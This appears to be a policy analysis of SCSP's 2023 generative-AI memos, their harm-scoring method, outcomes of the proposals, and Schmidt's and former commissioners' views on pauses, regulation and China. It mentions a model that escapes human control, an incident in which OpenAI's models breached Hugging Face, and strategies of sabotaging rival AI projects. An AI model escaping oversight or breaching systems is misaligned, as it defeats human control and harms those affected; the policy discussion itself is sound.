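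The arithmetic is weaker. SCSP warned that a score of 4 is not exactly twice a score of 2, but its formula adds and multiplies the scores as if it were. SCSP also suggested averaging all the harms in a category, which can hide a serious harm among irrelevant ones. Misdiagnosis, for example, is one of five harms listed under physical injury and has a magnitude of 0.525. If the regulator gives the other four the lowest possible scores, each has a magnitude of 0.04, and the category average is only 0.14. SCSP allowed regulators to avoid this by giving some harms more weight or by judging the worst one alone.

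### Scoring a model with no fixed use

SCSP's framework starts from a specific application, but people can use a frontier model for almost anything. Regulators would therefore have to assess each use of a new model separately. Health officials could assess it as a triage tool, and bank regulators as a way to judge loans. This approach would catch a good deal of misuse, because SCSP's examples of harm include fraud, disinformation and damage to power or water systems.

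As with TEVV, this method could miss a danger outside the listed uses, such as a homework app that helps someone with a pathogen. A model can also cause harm before its developer sells it. OpenAI's models were not working in any regulated sector when they breached Hugging Face. SCSP's framework would have applied only after the breach, as a review of a system that had already had a serious impact.

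None of the ten categories covers loss of human control over AI. The nearest example, "loss of autonomy", concerns systems that lead people to act against their will. SCSP called its examples illustrative, so a regulator could add one for a model that escapes human control.

The scoring would then cause a different problem, because a five-point scale cannot record that one harm is millions of times larger than another. A loss of control that is very unlikely but would harm everyone permanently would score 5 each for scale, scope and duration. It would score 1 for disproportionality because no group would suffer more than another, making the total 16 out of 20. Its likelihood would be 12 out of 20, with 1 each for probability and frequency and 5 each for difficulty of detection and of opting out. The magnitude would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, lower than the score for misdiagnosis by the triage tool.

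A hospital would still need the use-based review, because tests of a model's general abilities won't show whether it ranks that hospital's patients correctly. But someone also has to test the model itself, and neither SCSP's governance memo nor its framework assigned that job to anyone.

### The other five memos

SCSP's most expensive requests were in *Innovation Power for the Generative AI Flywheel*. SCSP wanted federal research spending to reach 1% of GDP by 2026, an increase of about $83 billion in two years. It also wanted an extra $14.2 billion for non-defence AI research, a figure based on the commission's old target. Its proposed "moonshots" included a system to advise national leaders by combining predictive models, an AI platform for scientific discovery, and a round-the-clock "medical shield" against biological threats. The shield is a safety measure against misuse and accidents,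 but SCSP gave no sum for it. It also did not earmark money for research on making AI itself safe.

In the same memo, SCSP cited the warning by heads of AI companies that the technology could be as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war. It argued that, if so, the country needed the unity and urgency to "drive next-generation innovation". The memo did not request safety research at that point, though a reader who took the warning seriously might have expected it to.

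For the Pentagon, SCSP's *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* proposed three steps to take "urgently":

- a Defense Experimentation Unit to try out AI models with front-line troops;
- a platform that would break down users' requests into tasks and complete some of them on its own;
- models adapted to military language and secrets.

All three steps were ways to use AI sooner or more widely. SCSP wanted cleared researchers to be able to inspect those models and trained staff to help commanders use them responsibly, but none of the steps was a testing programme like the one the commission had called for in 2021. SCSP also told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

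SCSP set the tightest schedule for the intelligence agencies. *Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Intelligence Community* called for generative AI tools across the agencies within two years and said that "speed is essential". It also asked for a directive by 1 March 2024 that would set out acceptable uses and include exemptions for handling private data on Americans. Agencies were to choose models that protected secrets, cited credible sources and rarely invented facts. These reliability requirements are sensible, but SCSP did not want unresolved questions about standards to delay adoption.

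In its foreign policy memo, SCSP asked the State Department to promote American technology platforms abroad and to lead the design of international bodies that would reduce high-consequence risks. SCSP's *Building the Generative Economy* focused on computing power, data and skilled people. It proposed immigration reform, a national commission on automation and jobs, and guidelines for using generative AI safely in classrooms.

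| Memo | Main request for competitiveness | Main request for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | $83 billion more in two years | A shield against biological threats, with no sum |
| Governance | A democratic model of regulation for others to copy | Election and TikTok measures in time for the 2024 vote |
| Economy | More computing power, better data networks and more AI talent | Guidelines for classrooms |
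| Foreign policy | Support for American platforms | International bodies to reduce serious risks |
| Defence | Three "urgent" steps towards wider use | Plans against AI-assisted attacks, with no date |
| Intelligence | Tools in use within two years | A directive on acceptable uses by March 2024 |

SCSP could be as specific about safety as about competitiveness when the danger was misuse at a known time, as with the elections. It was vaguer about dangers without a date, and the large sums it requested were for innovation. In the governance, research and defence memos, SCSP did not request work on keeping advanced AI under human control, even though it wrote in its introduction to the governance memo that people were "only beginning to grapple" with misalignment.

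### What became of the proposals

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| A code for AI media in elections, convened by NIST | Twenty companies signed their own accord in Munich in February 2024 |
| A lead agency to warn voters about AI media | Congress did not pass a law to create one |
| A common method to identify highly consequential uses | In March 2024 the White House defined high-risk uses, but only for agencies' own AI |
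| Restrictions on TikTok | Congress passed a law in April 2024 |
| A central AI authority | Congress has not created one |
| A G20 forum on AI risk | The G20 did not set it up; governments met at separate AI summits and later through the United Nations |
| $14.2 billion more for civilian AI research | Spending stayed at about $3 billion a year up to 2025 |
| A Defense Experimentation Unit | The Pentagon set up a similar "AI Rapid Capabilities Cell" in December 2024 |

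The TikTok law is the clearest match, although many members of Congress had wanted to restrict the app before SCSP wrote its memo. The law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. It also let the President apply the same rule to other apps controlled by foreign adversaries, which is part of the broader policy SCSP wanted. But the deadline fell in January 2025, after the election SCSP had hoped to protect. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times, and a group of mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026.

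Military and intelligence officials agreed with some of SCSP's advice but not always with its timetable. Department of Defense (2024) reported that the Pentagon's task force on generative AI had found many promising uses that needed experiments and repeated refinement, much as SCSP had argued. SCSP's *Intelligence Innovation* (2024) again urged the intelligence agencies to rapidly expand their use of generative AI. John Beieler, the top AI official in the office that oversees those agencies, told reporters that the agencies were not in "move-fast-and-break-things" mode, according to Newsday. One reason was that nobody could guarantee that sensitive data could be removed from a model.

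SCSP also kept promoting some of the commission's proposals. Its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Future Tech Transition* repeated the request for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, more than three years after the commission first made it.

SCSP wanted existing agencies to apply existing laws to AI, but it warned in 2023 that judges were becoming less willing to accept agencies' readings of those laws. In June 2024 the Supreme Court weakened SCSP's preferred approach by overturning the doctrine that had required judges to defer to agencies. Agencies can still regulate AI in their sectors, but companies now have a better chance of defeating them in court when a statute is unclear. SCSP had advised Congress to prepare by writing more precise laws.

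### Duties on frontier developers in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, ending developers' duty to report large models. As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to get a licence or pass a safety test before releasing a frontier model.

The binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, including a loss of control that causes injury or death. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent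 audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These laws apply to developers based on the size of their models and businesses, regardless of how customers use the technology, so they cover some dangers that SCSP's use-based method would miss. SCSP warned in 2023 that without a federal law on election media, the country would end up with a "patchwork" of state rules. Frontier developers now face a similar patchwork of state laws.

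The federal government still relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Reuters (2026) reported that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump in September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

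## What Schmidt, the staff and former commissioners said in public in 2023

Jason Matheny, a former commissioner, asked Congress in April 2023 for binding rules on frontier models, though SCSP did not ask for any that year. Interviews, speeches and testimony that year by Matheny, Schmidt and several others from the commission show how far they agreed.

Schmidt saw the commission's former staff as a group with a shared purpose. In June, at an event that SCSP co-hosted in Washington, he said that people who work for a commission and then join the government "are your emissaries", much as a company that places its own person inside another firm is likely to win that firm's business (FDD, transcript of *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, 2023). The former members broadly agreed on competing with China but disagreed about whether the law should constrain the companies building the most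 capable models.

### Two essays in February

At the end of February 2023, Schmidt published "Innovation Power" in the magazine Foreign Affairs. He credited Ukraine's success against Russia partly to the courage of its people, Russian weakness and Western support, and partly to innovation power, which he thought would decide future rivalries between countries. SCSP later put this idea at the centre of its report.

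At the FDD event Schmidt illustrated the idea with a Ukrainian government app. Citizens photographed Russian tanks, AI helped identify the targets, and soldiers destroyed them. He called this the main reason the first invasion force stalled, which overstates the app's role, since the Russians also had severe supply problems and met determined resistance. The example shows why he valued speed, but it concerns putting working software into use quickly, which a country could do while taking longer to test its next frontier model.

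He was much more worried in his other essay that month, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 24 February. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2023) wrote that generative AI had capabilities unknown even to its inventors. They asked what would happen if "an element of malice" emerged in it, and wrote that trust in AI would require aligning its aims with human goals.

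That is close to loss of control, which SCSP (2023) left out of its definition of misalignment seven months later. Schmidt had therefore put his name to the broader meaning before SCSP adopted the narrower one, though outsiders can't tell which of the three authors contributed the line about malice. In the letter he signed for the SCSP report, he used "aligns" in a different sense, hoping that the AI revolution "aligns with our democratic values".

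The three men preferred "strong cultural norms" to legal enforcement as a way to limit people's reliance on machines to tell them what is true. They were discussing excessive trust in chatbots, so this was not a rejection of all AI regulation. They also predicted that commercial motives would outweigh long-range thinking for the foreseeable future, which is a reason to doubt that companies would restrain themselves.

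### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google boss Eric Schmidt says pause on artificial intelligence research*, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, and they said the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". They wanted all the key developers to join a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly.

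Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review, a business newspaper, on 6 April that he opposed a six-month AI pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He also said that concerns about AI might be understated, because larger models showed "emergent behavior we don't understand". He feared a race to the bottom in which companies released products without knowing what they were doing. He wanted to bring everybody together as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. He thought a government response would be clumsy, because few officials understood the technology, and wanted to let the industry try first.

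He repeated this on NBC's Meet the Press, broadcast on 14 May. Fortune (2023) quoted him as preferring "an agreement among the key players" to premature regulation, and as saying that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Fortune's headline described him as telling the government to leave regulation to Big Tech, which is a little unfair, since he also wanted international agreement on which behaviour to prevent.

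Officials did lack expertise, but the race to the bottom that Schmidt described is a reason to legislate. In such a race, each company cuts its testing because it expects its competitors to do the same. A voluntary agreement leaves that incentive in place, and the first company to break the agreement gains the most. A legal requirement would at least bind every company in the country.

### What Schmidt meant by existential risk

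On 24 May Schmidt told chief executives at a Wall Street Journal conference in London that his concern about AI was "actually existential". NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quoted him defining "existential" as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". His examples were all of misuse. He expected AI systems to find unknown software flaws or "new kinds of biology" reasonably soon, and wanted to stop "evil people" from misusing them.

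NDTV reported that Schmidt had called for regulation, but it quoted no such call. Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) reported that he offered no solution and called the matter "a broader question for society".

Two weeks later, at the FDD event on 7 June, he used stricter definitions. He defined an extreme risk as one that could harm more than 10,000 people, a threshold he called arbitrary, and an existential risk as "getting rid of all humans on the planet". By those definitions, most of what he had described in London was extreme rather than existential. He said that AI was not yet such a danger but might become one.

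He also took a softer line on regulation than he had on Meet the Press, where he came across as more opposed to government involvement than he was. He advised against regulating AI until there was a clearer target, but said there was "going to be regulation around extreme risks". A reporter asked about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Schmidt called it a big jump to have inspectors reading companies' code, then added that it "may be necessary".

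Schmidt's most urgent request in June was for companies to keep their models secure. He cited Meta's LLaMA, which leaked to the public soon after its release to researchers. He didn't say who should make companies protect their models.

In London, Schmidt had compared AI with nuclear weapons, saying that people were alive because enriched uranium was so hard to get. He implied that AI has no such bottleneck. But in February he and his co-authors had written that the largest models were so expensive that few people would control them, and his commission had wanted to control exports of chip-making equipment. His contrast with uranium therefore holds better for stealing a model than for training one, since a thief can copy a finished model for almost nothing. Schmidt was right to worry about theft, but in these interviews he did not propose using the supply of chips to oversee training.

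In November, Schmidt described a danger closer to loss of control. He said at an event held by the news site Axios that the danger would come when computers began to make their own decisions, and that some experts thought this was two to four years away.

### Would a pause simply have benefited China?

Schmidt warned that AI was dangerous but opposed slowing down. He argued that China would not stop, so America had to stay ahead while its companies agreed on guardrails. This argument holds only if China continues at full speed and the United States can use its lead to make AI safer.

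To put the first assumption in numbers, suppose the United States leads by *L* months and pauses for *m* months, during which Chinese developers work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed. The remaining lead is *L* − *sm*. The table shows the remaining lead after a six-month pause, using invented starting leads.

| American lead before the pause | China at full speed (*s* = 1) | China at half speed (*s* = 0.5) |
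|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months behind | Level |

If the United States had only a small lead, Schmidt's fear was reasonable even with China working at half speed. With a lead of a year, the United States would have lost only part of its advantage during a pause.

There were some reasons to expect China to move more slowly. American export controls had limited its supply of advanced chips since October 2022. Baidu's chatbot disappointed investors when it launched in March 2023, and the company lost $3 billion in market value. Chinese developers also learned from American models, so a pause would have given them less to copy.

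Beijing was also regulating AI before Washington did. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described China that July as leading the way with rules on algorithms and chatbots. Schmidt showed he knew this at the FDD event, where he criticised a Chinese rule against AI that offended the spirit of the Communist Party. Such rules slowed the public release of chatbots, but they mostly concerned political content, and a company could obey them while training a more powerful model.

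Chinese policy was not fixed either. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that it had swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders saw the country's technological and economic position. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though competition still shaped how officials approached it. In a later article on a possible AI slowdown, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese officials pushed back against the idea, while the country's technology and policy experts were sceptical but did not reject it outright. A cautious planner could therefore sensibly assume full speed from China, but Schmidt stated it as a certainty.

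He also answered a different proposal from the one in the letter, whose signatories had asked all key developers to pause. In June he suggested that China's list of extreme and existential risks "may be the same as ours", and that nobody would know until someone had the conversation. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, replied that the Communist Party would welcome AI that could control every citizen. The two governments do disagree about surveillance, but they can still both want to prevent an engineered pandemic.

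The second assumption is weaker. A lead gives a country time for safety only if the country is willing to give up some of that lead. If every month of delay "simply benefits China", the United States can never justify delaying, however far ahead it is. The lead may still protect Americans from Chinese power, but it doesn't result in any extra testing.

Schmidt's best reply would have been that the lead should be saved for later, when models would be more dangerous and researchers would know better what to test. At a Senate hearing that April, Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days". The letter had suggested using the time to write shared safety protocols, but few people could have said exactly what those should contain. I think this is a good argument against a pause in 2023. But a later pause would require someone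 with enough information to know when to begin it and enough authority to stop the work. Schmidt wanted the government to hold off on the kind of rules that could have provided that information and authority.

Critics also ask who gains from the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing the race began with China's 2017 plan for AI, and reports that talk of a race has crowded out other policies and damaged international cooperation. Schmidt had investments that a slowdown might have hurt, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't show that he was wrong about China.

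### An expert panel without powers

In October Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, proposed an international body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Their article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), appeared in the Financial Times on 19 October, two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit. Like the IPCC, the new panel would review research for governments without doing its own. It would report on what AI models could do, what risks they posed and where they might be in three years.

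A fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), followed eight days later. Its seven authors, who included Schmidt, Matheny and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the panel to concentrate on safety and security and to avoid "acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority".

People who disagreed about regulation could all support the panel. Those who wanted licences could see it as a source of evidence for licensing, and those who thought governments too ignorant to regulate could see it as a way to educate them first. Its weakness was that companies held most of the important information. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted body would encourage companies to share it, and said the panel could otherwise rely on public information. But a company with an alarming test result would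 have had good reason to keep it private.

Governments soon created something similar. At the British summit they commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its second full edition was published in February 2026. The United Nations set up its own scientific panel in August 2025. Others had suggested an IPCC for AI years earlier, so Schmidt and his co-authors deserve only part of the credit.

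### What SCSP's staff said

Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive, co-moderated the FDD event. He said Congress had created the commission because a powerful technology was coming and China was organised and well funded, with a clear strategy. Later he asked how government and industry could work more closely when their competitor "doesn't have those challenges". The other moderator raised regulation, and reporters in the audience raised the security of AI products, existential risk and arms control.

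Bajraktari's questions as moderator are weak evidence of what he believes, and he had planned some that the speakers answered before he could ask them. In October he also attended a Senate forum on AI innovation, but it was closed to the public. On a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast the following March, the host introduced him as praising American innovation while giving a "dire warning" about what the country had to do. In these appearances he kept to SCSP's main theme of competition. Staff seldom contradict their chair in public, so his agreement with Schmidt shows little about whether they argued in private.

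### Matheny, Horvitz and Work

As president of RAND, Matheny testified to Congress at least three times between March and June 2023. On 8 March, he told the Senate homeland security committee that AI was advancing faster than government policy and that companies outside the national security system were driving that progress (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

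He made specific requests on 19 April, before a subcommittee on cybersecurity. The transcript, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has him calling for "a licensing regime" that covered models and the computing power used to build them. The government would be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to require guarantees of security before deployment. He also proposed several narrower measures:

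- Companies would have to report large computing clusters, training runs and models under the Defense Production Act.
- Cloud providers with Pentagon contracts would have to check the identity of all customers before letting them train large models.
- Exporters would need licences for advanced chips, which would include a way to slow them down remotely.
- The government would pay for research on chips that could block the training of large models without safeguards.

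That October, President Biden issued an order that used the same act to impose a similar reporting requirement, and Politico later reported that RAND had helped draft the order. Matheny's testimony is therefore better evidence of influence than most of the claims made about the commission's influence.

He agreed with Schmidt on several other points. He told the senators that an international pause would be "close to impossible" to verify, supported the chip controls and wanted democracies to keep the lead. He also worried most about theft, and thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity. That argument complicates the case for opposing a pause because of China, since faster American research also helps China if Chinese spies can steal a model as soon as an American company has trained it.

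On 22 June Matheny testified on the subject to the House science committee (Matheny 2023, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). In August he wrote about it in the Washington Post. GlobeSt (2023), a property news site, summarised his proposal as oversight of hardware, training and deployment. His RAND colleague Jeff Alstott told senators that such oversight would "bolster U.S. competitiveness" by making American products safer and more reliable. The commission had used the same argument in 2021 to support testing, and RAND was now using it to support binding rules.

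Eric Horvitz, still Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, as did the heads of the leading AI companies. He told Fortune that spring that he would rather see research speed up than stop for six months. Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models on 25 May, but its president, Brad Smith, presented the plan, so it is weak evidence of what Horvitz thought. Microsoft could also afford a licence more easily than a small competitor could.

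At the FDD event, a reporter asked about another part of Microsoft's plan, which called for regulating AI that runs critical infrastructure. Schmidt would not discuss the proposal itself, but warned that a rule written in the obvious way would ban such systems because they can't explain their decisions.

Robert Work, the commission's former vice chair, mostly discussed the armed forces and was not a prominent voice on commercial frontier models. An interviewer for ASPI, an Australian think tank, mentioned that Schmidt and Work had collaborated on SCSP's Offset-X plan. In 2021 Work had called it a "moral imperative" to find out whether autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people.

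| Person | Main post in 2023 | A six-month pause | Binding rules on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Chair of SCSP | Opposed | Against early rules; expected some on extreme risks |
| Bajraktari | Chief executive of SCSP | No prominent statement | SCSP requested none |
| Matheny | President of RAND | Thought it nearly impossible to verify | Asked for licences, reporting and limits on release |
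| Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Preferred faster research | His employer asked for licences |
| Work | Consultant and adviser to SCSP | No prominent statement | No prominent statement |

The differences partly reflect the speakers' jobs. Matheny led a research organisation that advises the government and sells no AI, and senators had invited him to recommend policy. Schmidt was often answering journalists' questions without notes. A prepared request to Congress is stronger evidence of a position than a reply on television, because the witness has chosen the words and expects questions about them.

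The audience also influences which dangers a speaker mentions. Matheny told the armed services subcommittee about cyber weapons, biological weapons and stolen models, but said little about loss of control, although he had written about human extinction 16 years earlier. He may have thought defence senators would respond better to threats from an enemy. Some of the commissioners' views are also secret. At the April hearing Senator Mike Rounds complained that even the chairs of other committees could not read the commission's classified findings.

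### Superintelligence Strategy and later positions

In December 2024 Schmidt told ABC News that when AI systems could improve themselves, people would need to think seriously about unplugging them. He set out a fuller position in March 2025 in "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

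The three authors argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They expected China to sabotage one, seeing it as a bid for permanent dominance or as something that might escape everyone's control, and they expected Washington to do the same to a Chinese project. They called this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government might begin by spying on a rival and covertly sabotaging its training runs, then move on to open cyber attacks or even strikes on data centres.

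They also wanted governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and requiring safeguards. The last part of the strategy covered competitiveness, including building more chip factories at home.

Two months earlier SCSP, with Schmidt as chair, had proposed several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. SCSP's memo and the paper agree on export controls, security and having ways to disable an enemy's AI, but disagree about whether the United States should rush to build AGI. Although Schmidt's name is on the paper, it can't be assumed to state SCSP's position, and the memo may not cover all of his views.

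The 2025 paper is a clear change from Schmidt's answer on the pause in 2023, when he said that slowing down would simply help China. He now argued that going too fast could provoke an attack, so restraint also served American interests. He had also moved closer to Matheny, who in 2023 had asked for controls built into chips and protection against theft.

But fear of sabotage is a dangerous way to secure restraint. Each government has to know how close the other is to superintelligence, and they have to agree on what counts as an attempt to build it. If China mistook an ordinary data centre for such an attempt, it might attack without cause. If it missed a hidden project, the threat of sabotage would not deter that project. A verified agreement would be safer, though Matheny's doubts about verification apply to it as well.

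Schmidt changed his emphasis again that August. In the New York Times, he and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI and pay more attention to using existing AI, as China was doing. He still wanted the United States to win. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, later invited Xu to discuss whether the two countries were in the same race. Goldman had written that June that Schmidt's view of AI, business and defence as parts of one global contest was becoming the consensus in Washington.

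Horvitz became more outspoken about regulation. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he said that regulation and reliability controls could help the field move faster. That October, he and colleagues reported in the journal Science that AI-designed versions of toxic proteins could go undetected by the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They also reported that they had worked with suppliers to improve the software.

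Matheny's main request, for federal licences, has made the least progress, and even the reporting duty he proposed lapsed with Biden's order.
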